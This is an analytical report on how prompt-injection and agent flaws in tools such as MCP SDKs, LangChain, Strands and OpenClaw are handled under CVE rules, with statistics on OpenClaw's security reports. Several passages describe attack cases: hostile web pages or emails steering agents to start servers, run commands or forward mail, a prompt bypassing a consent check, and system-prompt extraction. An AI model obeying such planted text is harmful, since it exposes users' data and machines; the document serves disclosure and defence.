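A login requirement doesn't always keep attackers out. Bisheng required an account, but anyone could register one. GPT Researcher usually runs on its user's own computer, but OX found that a malicious web page could reach it through the user's browser and start a command. A maintainer would have been wrong to close that report because the program runs locally.

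For coding tools, the decision depended on whether the user had to approve the change. OX found that hostile web content could make Windsurf's agent add an MCP server to its configuration, and that Windsurf then started the server without asking. This attack received a CVE number. Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini CLI required at least one click, and their developers considered that enough. VentureBeat argues that the click offers little protection if the user can't see which command they are approving. Unlike those developers, OpenClaw's maintainers acknowledged a comparable flaw in their configuration guard.

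OX's advisory lists five cases that other researchers had already reported individually, including CVE-2025-54136 in Cursor and CVE-2025-49596 in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own tool for testing servers. So an application can have a CVE for letting an attacker run commands while the SDK that runs them has none.

### What would a fix in the SDK have changed?

OX proposed several changes to the SDKs and said that a single one would have instantly protected every downstream project. But a project gets such a change only when it upgrades, and the proposals vary widely in what they would have prevented.

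One proposal was to restrict which commands STDIO can start. CSO Online describes it as an allowlist that blocks command shells and other high-risk programs, but a list of forbidden programs is a denylist, which had already failed to protect OpenClaw. A true allowlist can also be bypassed. Flowise, a tool for building agents, already permitted only certain commands and removed special characters, but OX got through by putting its own command in a permitted program's arguments.

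LiteLLM's fix has the same limitation. Dholakia and Jaffer describe a check that compares the command's name with a list of seven, including the program OX had used against Flowise. The list also includes Python, which runs whatever code it is given. The rule that only an administrator can now test new servers is probably the more valuable part of the fix. An SDK could not have supplied that rule, because it can't identify LiteLLM's administrators.

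The allowlist also disrupted existing users. Dholakia and Jaffer warn that a server configured before the upgrade won't start unless its command is on the list, so the operator may have to add the command or change it. The same restriction in the official SDKs could have affected every application that upgraded. Developers who write servers in Go or Rust often distribute them as programs with their own names, which no default list could include in advance.

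OX also suggested that applications start servers only from a manifest, a file that declares how to run a particular server. If users can supply their own manifests, an attacker can too. If the SDK accepts only manifests signed by verified developers, someone has to verify those developers, and a developer testing a server they have just written needs an exception.

The most practical suggestion was an option that developers would have to switch on before the SDK accepted commands they hadn't set in advance. OX complained that nothing in the SDK alerts developers to the danger, and this option would have done so. It might also have stopped the attacks on Letta and DocsGPT. Their web pages didn't offer STDIO, so the developers would have had little reason to switch the option on, and the altered requests would have failed. It would have protected Windsurf and Cursor less, because an editor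 that lets people add any server needs the option on all the time. The change would have broken some applications after an upgrade, but developers could have repaired most of them with one line of code.

The case against any restriction is that STDIO exists to start arbitrary local programs. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic argues that a limit would either break that function or move the attack into the program being started. The Flowise bypass supports the claim that the attack would move, although OX presents the bypass as evidence against Anthropic. The argument is much weaker against the opt-in option, because that option doesn't forbid anything.

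Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, told VentureBeat that when so many independent projects fail in the same way, it "stops being a developer mistake". OX found that few projects filtered commands, which is good evidence that the SDK was easy to misuse but doesn't show that any of its controls failed. Under OpenClaw's policy, the opt-in option would count as hardening, and MCP's maintainers could have added it while still refusing to call the original behavior a vulnerability. As of May 1, 2026, only the guidance had changed.

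### MCP's current policy

As of July 2026, the MCP project's *Security Policy* covers flaws in the specification and the official SDKs, such as login bypasses, injection bugs, sandbox escapes, stolen sessions, leaked tokens and access to another customer's data. The project takes private reports through GitHub, in the affected repository.

According to the policy, the SDK doesn't protect an STDIO client and server from each other because the client starts the server on the same machine, and both may have the same privileges. A malicious server doesn't need a bug in the SDK, because the user has already run its code. A malicious client has full control over the process it started. If a report shows only that one of them can crash, hang or overload the other, the maintainers want it filed as an ordinary public issue.

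Such a report comes back into scope if an attacker can reach the same SDK code through one of MCP's remote transports, or if the flaw leads to a sandbox escape. For example, if a malformed message crashes an SDK's message parser, that is an ordinary bug when the parser only handles messages between two programs on one laptop. It is a vulnerability if the parser also reads messages from the internet, because a stranger could then shut down a public server. An operator who runs an STDIO server with reduced privileges has to enforce the privilege separation with other software, since "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox".

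These rules don't clearly cover OX's finding. The exclusion applies to crashes and overloads, but OX showed that outsiders could run commands. The attackers were third parties who caused a legitimate client to start the wrong program, not malicious clients or servers. A web form that accepts commands is reachable over the internet, but it belongs to the application and isn't one of MCP's remote transports. Under a strict reading of the policy, a report like this is left to the application's maintainers.

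A flaw in one official SDK may exist in the others, because their developers often implement the same part of the specification in the same way. The maintainers who receive a report check which other SDKs it affects and work with those teams to release fixes and advisories together. If one team published early, attackers could use the information to find the flaw in the other SDKs. If the flaw is in the specification itself, the SDK maintainers refer it to the people responsible for the specification. GitHub issues the CVE numbers.

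Proposals for safer defaults can go to the Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group, whose scope includes isolating STDIO processes. The group also works with SDK maintainers on security defaults across languages. Someone who wants an opt-in for risky commands could propose it there without first proving that the current behavior is a vulnerability.

MCP's next major revision, released on July 28, 2026, gave developers more to get right. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarizes an analysis by the internet infrastructure company Akamai. The revision removed some older risks and made OAuth 2.1, a standard for granting access, mandatory. But servers no longer have to remember each session, so the client can hold that information. An attacker might alter it to take over a task or see someone else's data. Kale, who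 builds agent systems for companies, likewise writes in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the systems they run.

A server's developer can check whether the client has altered the information, and a report about a missing check would normally go to that server's maintainers. If dozens of servers lacked the same check, MCP's maintainers would again have to decide whether the specification required too much of implementers.

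## How does a prompt-injection flaw get a CVE number?

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) decide which flaws get a CVE number. Most open-source projects are not CNAs, so a researcher can obtain a number from an outside CNA for a report that the maintainers have closed.

All CNAs work under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). Version 4.2.0 took effect on August 25, 2026. The rules distinguish what a CNA must do from what it should or may do. Most of the provisions on recognizing a vulnerability are only recommendations, so two CNAs can follow them and still reach opposite decisions on the same report.

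### Is it a vulnerability?

The CVE program defines a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and also as a set of conditions that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". OpenClaw's boundary-bypass test covers only explicit policies, because it requires a control that the project promised to enforce. Under the CVE definition, a CNA could argue that every email assistant has an implicit policy against sending its owner's passwords to strangers.

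Under other rules, a CNA shouldn't recognize a vulnerability unless the behavior has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. Nor should it recognize one merely because somebody got past a detection technique that is imperfect by nature. A filter that scans web pages for hostile instructions is such a technique, so a new wording that gets past it wouldn't merit a CVE number. A specific bug in the filter's code might, and so might a filter that is fundamentally ineffective.

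CNAs give default settings more weight than OpenClaw does. They should treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, particularly if the defaults are surprising, poorly documented or open to direct exploitation. They may make an exception for defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. OpenClaw documents that commands run on the host without approval prompts, so a CNA could exempt that default, but it is doubtful that the default is widely known among people who installed the program for tasks such as sorting email.

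If the supplier, meaning the company or project that makes the product, decides that a vulnerability exists, CNAs should agree. There is no equivalent rule for cases where the supplier decides that none exists.

The assignment rules mention AI once. A CNA must not make the type of technology, such as AI or machine learning, its sole basis for deciding whether to assign a number. A maintainer who can't patch the model may have a good reason to close a report, but CNAs should assign numbers whether or not a fix is available.

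After a CNA recognizes a vulnerability, it must decide how many CVE numbers to assign. Flaws that developers can fix independently should get separate numbers, so ninety-nine wordings of one injection would get at most one. When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality or specification, each vulnerable implementation gets its own number if there is a secure way to use that functionality or specification. Otherwise, one number covers them all. In the MCP dispute, a dozen applications received separate numbers and the SDK received none, which fits the case where a secure way exists.

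### Who may assign the number?

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, must get the first chance to assign a CVE number, a right called first refusal in the rules. But the program had only 502 CNAs at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), so most open-source projects depend on a CNA run by someone else.

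An agent project can get a CVE number for a flaw in four main ways. The first three examples below come from GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a database page that lists CVE records about prompt injection.

| Route | Who usually starts it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's CNA | The maintainers, from a draft advisory | CVE-2026-44246 in nnU-Net, a research tool that let an AI agent sort issues written by strangers |
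| A CNA run by the project, its company or its foundation | The project or its security team | CVE-2026-46580 in the code editor Eclipse Theia, assigned by the Eclipse Foundation |
| A CNA run by a researcher or database company | The finder, or the company itself | CVE-2026-75130 in Context7, an MCP server, assigned by VulnCheck |
| The CNA of last resort | The maintainers or the finder | CVE-2025-46059 in LangChain, assigned by MITRE |

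GitHub's route suits volunteers because they can write the advisory and request the number in the same place. Running a CNA takes more work. An organization can register interest through a CVE Program form, but it needs an approved scope, a public contact who answers promptly, a published disclosure policy and a site where anyone can read its advisories without logging in. A CNA gets the first chance to decide whether a flaw in its own products should receive a CVE number.

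A foundation can assign CVE numbers for many projects at once. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which runs a CNA for software written in Erlang and related languages, uses a test much like OpenClaw's. An attacker must be able to trigger the flaw, and the flaw must violate the product's intended security model. According to the foundation's guidance, "if there is no security mechanism being bypassed, there is no vulnerability". The foundation also considers whether the flaw affects people who follow the documentation. A prompt injection report that OpenClaw closed would probably fail this test too.

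Database companies publish CVE records on a much larger scale. VulnCheck published 8,311 in about six months, for all kinds of software, and some cover flaws that the maintainers had already announced without a number. For example, a flaw in Vibe-Trading, an open-source trading agent, had an advisory on GitHub and became public on July 29, 2026. VulnCheck published a CVE record for it on October 21, twelve weeks later. Maintainers who don't request a number may therefore still get one, with somebody else's description and score.

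A CNA of last resort handles cases that no other CNA covers. MITRE, which runs one, prefers that the supplier request the CVE number but accepts a request from the finder if the supplier is unwilling or can't be reached. The finder must name the affected product, categorize the flaw and state in good faith that it is new and valid. MITRE then checks, as far as is practical, whether there is reasonable evidence for the flaw and whether its essential details are public.

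If a flaw is already public, the CNA with first refusal has 72 hours to respond to a request for a number. If it declines or doesn't respond, a Root (an organization that oversees a group of CNAs) must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign a number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. If the flaw isn't public and the CNA finds no vulnerability, the person who wants the number has to start a dispute.

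### Notification and judgment

A CNA that didn't make the product should make a good-faith effort to notify the supplier before it assigns a number, but no rule requires the supplier's consent. The CNA of last resort may skip the notification for suppliers that aren't CNAs, to save resources. That exception covers most volunteer projects. MITRE leaves coordination to the finder and the supplier, so if the finder doesn't contact the maintainers, they may first hear of the CVE from a user whose scanner flagged it.

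CNAs are supposed to use judgment on difficult questions, such as whether the evidence is sufficient, whether a default is insecure and whether someone has violated an implicit policy. In unusual cases they should consult others. If a CNA still can't decide, it should assign a number so that people can identify and discuss what the rules call a "vulnerability-like" issue.

That instruction conflicts with OpenClaw's policy, partly because the CVE catalogue and the project have different purposes. The catalogue exists so that everyone can refer to a problem by the same name, and a doubtful entry does it little harm. Doubtful entries mainly harm maintainers, whose users tend to treat a CVE number as proof that the software needs a patch.

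### What happens when maintainers disagree?

A maintainer who thinks a CVE record is wrong can dispute it under a procedure the CVE Program (2022) introduced in version 1.0 of its dispute policy. The maintainer sends a written argument to the CNA responsible for the record, ideally with evidence such as the project's security policy. The CNA has three business days to acknowledge the dispute and another five to decide, although it can ask for more time. If an extension exceeds 15 business days, the maintainer may take the dispute to the Root. Further appeals go to a top-level Root and then to the Council of Roots, whose decisions are final.

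The CNA can correct the record or reject the number. If the objection is valid but the CNA won't change the record, the CNA of last resort adds a "disputed" tag and an explanation once the appeals are over. It can also publish a record with the tag from the start, when people agree that a bug exists but not that it is a vulnerability. Under this policy, a patch doesn't prove that the bug was a vulnerability. The CVE Program's older *Process to Correct Counting Issues* explains that one person's vulnerability is another person's "security hardening opportunity".

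Researchers use the procedure too. In January 2026, the CVE Board (2026), which governs the program, discussed an anonymized case in which a vendor's CNA decided that a report about open-source software did not describe a vulnerability. A second CNA disputed the decision on the researcher's behalf. MITRE put the two in contact, and the second CNA eventually published the record itself. Board members said that the 72-hour limit for assigning a number was meant to start only after someone had determined that a vulnerability exists, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Version 4.2.0, released seven months later, still doesn't state when the first 72-hour period begins.

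#### The dispute over LangChain's Gmail tools

CVE-2025-46059 concerns LangChain's GmailToolkit, a component that lets a model read and send email. MITRE reserved the number on April 22, 2025, and published the record on July 29. According to the original record, a crafted email could use indirect prompt injection to run code and compromise the application. "Indirect" means that the hostile text arrives in material the model reads, not in a message from its user.

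The same day, CISA added a score of 9.8, which assumes that the attacker needs no account and no action by the victim. ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-46059* (2025), a change history, dates the supplier's objection to August 4, while the official record dates it to August 3. LangChain's developers dispute the record because the ability to run code came from "user-written code" that ignored LangChain's security practices, according to the note now in the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-46059* (2025).

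If they are right, a secure way to use the toolkit exists, so under today's rules any CVE number should go to the application that used it insecurely. If the insecure code existed only in a demonstration, there should be no CVE number, because CNAs shouldn't assign them to products that were never publicly available.

But the supplier's note doesn't mention a different harm described in the complaint. In the LangChain forum thread *Security Vulnerability*, a user asking for a release date wrote that hostile text in an email could make the agent forward the victim's messages or send new ones. That attack needs no extra code, because the toolkit already reads and sends email. OpenClaw's test would exclude the attack unless it got past a restriction on those tools, but the CVE definition could include it as a violation of an implicit policy.

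The tag has barely changed how others present the flaw. Intruder, a security company that tracks CVEs, still lists it as "critical", with a score of 9.8, next to the word "disputed". Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46059* describes the issue as a vulnerability and offers no mitigation that meets the company's criteria. The forum user had heard about it from the National Vulnerability Database and Black Duck, a commercial scanner, and wanted to know when LangChain would release a fixed version, though there is nothing to release if the supplier is right.

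JFrog's *Vulnerability or Not a Vulnerability?* (2026) describes a similar dispute over "ip", a small JavaScript library with a function that misjudged whether an address was public. The bug received a "critical" CVE. The volunteer who maintained the library objected that the security impact was dubious, and he archived the project because of the dispute. Other developers then posted examples of software that the bug would have exposed to attack. The maintainer was probably right that most users were safe, but the CVE still described a real flaw.

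A dispute can stay open indefinitely, according to *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the CVE program's podcast, We Speak CVE. At the board's October 1, 2025 meeting, some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make final determinations, while others preferred to leave both positions on the record and let users decide (CVE Board, 2025). Letting users decide works only if they see both positions. The rules require an explanation in every disputed record, but *CVE-2026-35021 Detail*, NVD's page on a disputed flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code, shows the "disputed" label without a reason.

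### The weakness type for prompt injection

A CVE record must state the type or cause of the flaw and should do so with an entry from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The entry for prompt injection is CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. It applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024. CWE's editors classify it under command injection, the family of flaws in which a program treats data as a command.

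CWE-1427 fits agents less well than its name suggests. According to a note in the entry, CNAs should make sure that the fault lies in how the product builds the prompt, and a different type may be more accurate if the product took text from a third party that it shouldn't have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". Most attacks on agents work this way. VulnCheck filed its records for two finance agents, Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha, under CWE-1427 alone, though both titles include the words "Indirect Prompt Injection".

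GCVE's page listed 19 CVE records citing the type in mid-October 2026. By mid-November there were 29, the newest published on November 11. The count has grown fast from a very small base, but it is a poor measure of how many prompt injection flaws have CVE numbers. For example, it leaves out the LangChain record, which CISA filed under code injection, and includes a flaw in MCP Calculate Server, which ran mathematical expressions as code. The maintainers could fix that flaw in the ordinary way, whether or not a model had sent the expression.

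At least one of the 29 seems to be there by mistake. Johnson Controls, which makes building equipment, used CWE-1427 for an installer that can load the wrong file. The company probably meant CWE-427, which covers unsafe search paths and differs by one digit.

### Three records and a boundary test

CVE records that involve prompt injection differ in what the attacker achieved. GitLab assigned CVE-2024-3303 to a flaw in its own product that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. Amazon assigned CVE-2026-78379 to a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, an open-source collection of tools that it maintains. VulnCheck assigned CVE-2026-126767 to a flaw in the chat assistant in REMS, a monitoring product by OpsTree Solutions.

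The Strands flaw clearly passes a boundary-bypass test because the code failed to apply a control that Amazon's developers had promised. One of the tools runs Python code, normally only after a person consents. A crafted prompt could make the model call that tool through a second tool without that consent. The developers fixed this in version 0.8.5. Amazon scored the flaw 9.2 under CVSS 4.0 and 8.1 under CVSS 3.1.

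GitLab's flaw probably passes as well. GitLab promises that only people with permission can read a private issue, and someone without permission could get its contents. GitLab also serves many people who don't trust each other, and keeping their data apart is part of what it sells. That matters even if, as a strict reader might object, no permission check failed because the assistant read the issue for a user who had access and then passed it on.

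The REMS flaw would almost certainly fail. A logged-in user could get the assistant to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. VulnCheck mentions no password or customer data in those instructions and says that they could help an attacker write further injections. It rates the damage to confidentiality as low and the flaw as medium, with a CVSS 3.1 score of 4.3. The case for a CVE number rests on the assumption that hiding the prompt was an implicit security policy. Some developers do rely on that secrecy, but it is weak protection because the model can repeat its instructions.

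VulnCheck's records for Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha are harder to classify because they concern missing controls, while OpenClaw's test looks for a control that failed. Both agents could read web pages and run commands, and neither had a list of permitted commands or an approval step. Hostile text on a page could therefore make Vibe-Trading run commands on the machine, or make LangAlpha run them inside a sandbox. VulnCheck scored both flaws 8.8, and the CNA rules on insecure defaults support treating them as vulnerabilities. Vibe-Trading's maintainers evidently agreed, since they published an advisory and released a fixed version.

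### What guidance exists for AI flaws?

To give CNAs more specific help, the CVE Program's AI Working Group presented a draft playbook to the Board at the October 2025 meeting, for organizations that release products with AI features. The draft was meant to clarify when prompt injection flaws and bugs in how programs load model files should receive CVE numbers. The group's main point was that most issues arise in the applications that use AI models, not in the models themselves.

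That supports how agent maintainers have divided responsibility, but it doesn't settle which applications are at fault. The Board discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post and asked for a clearer distinction between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits. A related proposal to put worked examples on the CVE website received broad support. It is unclear whether the group published the playbook. The assignment rules that took effect in August 2026 don't mention prompt injection.

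AI companies' own policies usually offer little guidance on AI vulnerabilities. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors, found that 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but only 18% explicitly recognized AI vulnerabilities. Application providers often had generic policies that didn't address AI.

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, presented at the AISec workshop, Maugeri (2025) tried to measure what share of CVE records concerns AI. He built a system of several AI agents to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. One agent proposed a category for each record and another criticized the choice. The categories were flaws unrelated to AI, conventional flaws in the AI supply chain (the software used to build and run AI), and "adversarial AI", meaning attacks on the AI itself. The system then sorted the adversarial AI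 records by attack type, using a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency.

About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Conventional supply-chain flaws made up 1.05% of all records and adversarial AI only 0.52%, or about 670. Disclosures in the adversarial category increased from 2024 onward. Several of NIST's attack types had few records, which Maugeri took as a sign that they need more research and more detailed reporting.

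Small labeling errors can greatly change the counts for categories this rare. If the system had mislabeled one in 200 of the unrelated records as adversarial, those errors would have produced about 630 records, nearly the whole category. The two-to-one ratio between conventional and adversarial flaws is more plausible than the exact percentages because it agrees with what the Working Group told the Board. The ratio also predates most of the agent records of 2026.

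### Routing and the CNA of last resort

On July 30, 2026, the CVE Program held an online forum on vulnerabilities found by AI tools, including those in ordinary software. According to the program's notes (2026), Daniel Larson of CISA said the tools were finding flaws in abandoned projects and in dependencies, the libraries that other programs use. In such cases it may be unclear who should assign a CVE number.

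CNAs of last resort then have to decide with incomplete technical information, because they rely on suppliers to explain the product, and overloaded suppliers may not confirm a finding before the disclosure deadline. Several of these CNAs may have to work out who should handle a case, then transfer the record if the responsible party is found later. Larson added that growing queues and shorter deadlines create bottlenecks.

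Agent projects are especially exposed to this problem because a report might concern the agent, the framework, an MCP server or an underlying library, and each may have a different CNA or none. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, told the forum that CVE procedures suit organizations with security teams and can burden volunteers. He wanted assessments to consider each project's security policy and scope. Participants reached no clear agreement on broader changes to the program.

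MITRE also acknowledges that 2026 has brought "substantial challenges", largely because of AI. For the second half of the year, it planned to process requests faster when suppliers prove they control their web domain, automate more checks on request data, and introduce tools to help triage claims. The faster processing would favor maintainers who request a CVE number themselves over finders who request one without the maintainers.

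### AI companies as researcher CNAs

In April 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads CISA's vulnerability coordination branch, said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should be better represented in the CVE Program. The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out terms for their participation. During the six-month trial, leading AI companies could assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models find in other people's software. The program would then review the results and continue, change or end the arrangement.

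A participating company must supply reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding and identify the weakness type and affected versions. It must also notify maintainers before going public and include a proposed fix when feasible, unless the maintainers have said they don't want one.

The pilot also bars the company from assigning a number for a supplier that is itself a CNA. If a project's security policy names a different CNA, the company must work with that CNA first, unless the CNA's terms make this impossible. It must tell other suppliers that they may choose their own CNA. If no CNA has assigned a number after 72 hours, the company can assign one and publish the record.

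Three days is a short time for a volunteer with a day job. A maintainer can get some control by naming a CNA in the project's security policy before any report arrives. This seems worthwhile for agent projects because the program encourages participants to test widely used products, products from unresponsive suppliers, and software not covered by a supplier's CNA.

Participants in the pilot must not assign a CVE number to a flaw that matters only in installations that are unsupported or have little real-world relevance. This condition is closer to OpenClaw's approach than the general rules are. OpenClaw doesn't support sharing one gateway among people who distrust each other, so an AI company would have to refuse a number for a flaw that requires such a setup, even if its model had demonstrated the attack.

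### When nobody completes the record

A CVE number is of limited use to a scanner unless the record lists the affected product and versions in machine-readable form. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, has traditionally added these details, along with severity scores and weakness types, but it no longer does so for every record. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026), a blog post from April, reported that NIST had abandoned 29,000 CVEs. That figure may be unreliable, because the same post wrongly attaches LiteLLM's CVE number to the general MCP flaw.

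The effect on agent projects depends on who assigned the number. For the Strands flaw, Amazon supplied scores, a product identifier, and the affected and fixed versions, so users lose little if NVD adds nothing. GitHub's record for nnU-Net also lists the fixed version. MITRE prefers covering more flaws to describing each one fully, because researching scores and weakness types for someone else's product takes time. It may reconsider if the software turns out to be widely used.

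LangChain's disputed record needed more work. Its vendor, product and version fields all contain "n/a", although the description names LangChain 0.3.51. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told the July forum that incomplete product data leads to false alarms and manual checking. Intruder lists NVD's status for this record as "Deferred". NVD's *CVE-2025-46059 Detail* (2025) still had no NVD assessment when NVD last modified it on June 17, 2026, so there was no NVD score to compare with CISA's 9.8, which predates the supplier's objection.

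## How many reports arrive, and how many are valid?

CVE records cover only flaws that someone has recognized as vulnerabilities, so they don't show how many reports maintainers rejected. Few projects publish that number, but OpenClaw does. According to Steinberger's post for OpenClaw, the project received 1,309 reports from January 10 to April 30, 2026. By the end of that period, the maintainers had published 535 of them as advisories and closed 746 as invalid.

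| | All reports | Marked critical | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,309 | 109 | 1,200 |
| Published | 535 (41%) | 14 (13%) | 521 (43%) |
| Closed as invalid | 746 (57%) | 95 (87%) | 651 (54%) |
| Neither | 28 (2%) | 0 | 28 (2%) |

The 28 reports in the last row were probably still under review.

OpenClaw received an average of 11.8 reports a day over 111 days, or about 83 a week. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimates that a popular open-source project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. If triage took half an hour per report, OpenClaw's reports would take one person almost six hours a day, including weekends, and more than half of that time would go to invalid reports.

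Steinberger concludes that the closer a report is to "critical", the more likely it is to be nonsense. His figures support this for critical reports, but he doesn't break down the rest into high, medium and low. Part of the gap may come from labeling. A reporter can propose a severity, and the maintainers can lower it before they publish. A real flaw filed as critical but published as "high" would not be counted among the 109. Rejected reports probably keep their original label, because nobody has a reason to correct it.

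### Did the flow slow down?

Steinberger gave earlier figures in a talk that April. AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, a machine-written summary of the talk, lists 1,142 reports, or about 16.6 a day. Ninety-nine of these were marked critical, and the maintainers had published roughly 469.

The two averages probably start on different dates, which may explain the steep drop from 16.6 to 11.8 reports a day within a few weeks. At 16.6 a day, 1,142 reports take 69 days to arrive. If Steinberger had counted from January 10, those 69 days would have ended around March 20, before his talk. His count therefore probably starts near the end of January, when OpenClaw published its first advisories. The later average includes about three earlier weeks, which were presumably quieter.

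The totals are a better guide than the averages. Between the talk and April 30, the number of reports rose by 167, which would have taken only ten days at the earlier rate. The summary doesn't date the talk, but its figure of 469 published advisories almost matches the 470 that Suwansathit and colleagues counted up to April 15. If Steinberger spoke by about April 15, the 167 reports arrived over at least 15 days, at a rate of at most about 11 a day. This supports his claim that the number of incoming reports had "dropped significantly", although he gives no weekly figures. The share that maintainers published stayed at 41%.

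Zhang and colleagues found 602 published advisories up to May 15, which extends the record a little further. The first three rows below come from Suwansathit and colleagues. The last two are differences between the published totals.

| Period in 2026 | Advisories published | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 to February 16 | 73 | 4.3 |
| February 17 to 28 | 150 | 12.5 |
| March 1 to April 15 | 247 | 5.4 |
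| April 16 to 30 | 65 | 4.3 |
| May 1 to 15 | 67 | 4.5 |

The number of advisories published peaked in late February and had fallen by more than half by spring. Reports may have arrived weeks earlier, however, and maintainers sometimes publish advisories in batches. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked* (2026), a hostile but detailed blog post, counts 39 published on April 17.

A later figure covers only the Trail of Bits audit. According to ClawBeat, the audit's 24 confirmed vulnerabilities were spread across 27 private advisories, so very few of the auditors' reports can have been worthless. The audit was part of a program described in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, in which security engineers review findings before they reach the maintainers. Most people who send reports to OpenClaw have no such reviewer, so the maintainers have to review those findings themselves.

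### Which parts of OpenClaw had the flaws?

Suwansathit and colleagues used the patches as evidence when they sorted the 470 advisories. Their full breakdown is as follows.

| Part of the system | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Passing the model's requests to tools | 69 | 14.7% |
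| Sandbox container | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | 3 | 0.6% |
| Connection to the model's provider | 2 | 0.4% |
| Communication between agents | 1 | 0.2% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with seven advisories rated critical and 47 rated high. Only 13 of the 470 advisories (under 3%) concerned the text the model reads or the connection to its provider. In a set of 119 advisories, flyingpenguin put three in a similar category, also under 3%. Both figures partly reflect OpenClaw's scope rules.

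Some of the larger numbers come from one mistake repeated many times. OpenClaw had 15 adapters for messaging platforms, each with its own code for checking who was allowed to contact the agent. Suwansathit and colleagues traced the flaws in these adapters to a single recurring mistake, identifying senders by details that can change on the platform, such as a display name. A project with the same design error in one adapter would have had one advisory. Many of the flaws in the command rules also shared a cause, the assumption that a program can recognize a command by examining its text.

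Zhang and colleagues wanted advisories they could match to vulnerable code. Starting with the 602 published by May 15, they looked for the change that fixed each flaw and retrieved the affected files from just before it. They dropped 130 advisories because they couldn't find the fix and another 26 because the files contained no JavaScript or TypeScript for their scanners to read, which left 446.

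Of these, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low, so about two-thirds were medium or low. The researchers took the ratings from OpenClaw's maintainers and GitHub's reviewers and did not reassess them. The most common type, with 77 advisories, was incorrect authorization, meaning the program let someone do something they had no right to do. The next most common were path traversal (31), where a crafted file path leads outside the permitted folder, and command injection (30). The sample contained 84 types of weakness, most of which also occur in software unrelated to AI.

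### Who sends the reports?

In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Fort, AISLE's co-founder and chief scientist, credited the company with 15 of the 73 OpenClaw advisories published by mid-February, or 21%. AISLE uses an autonomous AI system to look for vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in a ranking that it leads and in the post's argument that agent software needs more auditing. Readers can check its count against the credits on the advisories, but two months later the total had grown to 470. If AISLE had found no more, its share would have been about 3%.

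In the rest of Fort's table, five named GitHub accounts had four to nine credits each, and everyone else together had 31. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the same 73 advisories as a "coordinated" audit, which fits poorly with so many separate names. The account in second place, vincentkoc, had nine credits and apparently belongs to Vincent Koc, now chief architect at the OpenClaw Foundation. Koc told GitHub that Steinberger had ignored him, so he turned to security to get Steinberger's attention.

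Other reporters have similar motives. Steinberger calls every CVE against OpenClaw "a career trophy". Researchers can list a CVE on a résumé, and companies can cite one in their marketing. These rewards encourage people to file reports about a famous project, even if a less famous one needs their help more.

AI tools have made reports much easier to file. In his talk, Steinberger said many of the reports seemed to come from agents, but the maintainers still had to read them carefully because no automated system could be trusted to settle every case. According to Axios, OpenClaw has made the problem worse for other projects, because almost anyone can set up an agent that searches open-source code for flaws and submits reports without supervision. Robinson says many people who submit reports now lack the knowledge to answer a maintainer's follow-up questions.

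An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives an idea of how many bad reports a tool could produce. They ran their search rules on OpenClaw's June 2026 code with two scanners, which returned 3,473 and 3,756 findings. When they checked 25 findings from each, only six of the 50 showed the weakness the rule was meant to detect. The sample is small, and the rules were designed to miss as little as possible. But a person who forwarded the raw output would have sent the maintainers more reports in an afternoon than they had received in the project's first months, and most would have been wrong.

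flyingpenguin suspects that something like this lies behind the April 17 batch. Its author noticed that 20 advisories credited an account with no other public activity, and concluded that one automated tool had found flaws that appeared to come from many people. That is an inference from account names and dates. Even if it is correct, the advisories were published, so the maintainers had accepted the flaws as real.

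### What the counts leave out

The maintainers decide which reports are valid, and nobody outside the project has published a review of the 746 they closed. Steinberger's examples of bad reports, such as complaints that an agent runs commands, are convincing, but he chose them and they may not be typical. The 746 could also include reports about hostile text in an agent's memory, which would be harder to justify closing. If OpenClaw changed its scope rules, the valid share would change even if the code and the reports stayed the same.

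Duplicates may also raise the share of closed reports. If four people report the same flaw, the maintainers need only one advisory. GitHub has no separate state for duplicates, so the other three reports may be counted as closed, making the reporters look less competent than they were. Steinberger doesn't give a number for duplicates, so 57% is best read as the share of reports that led to no advisory of their own.

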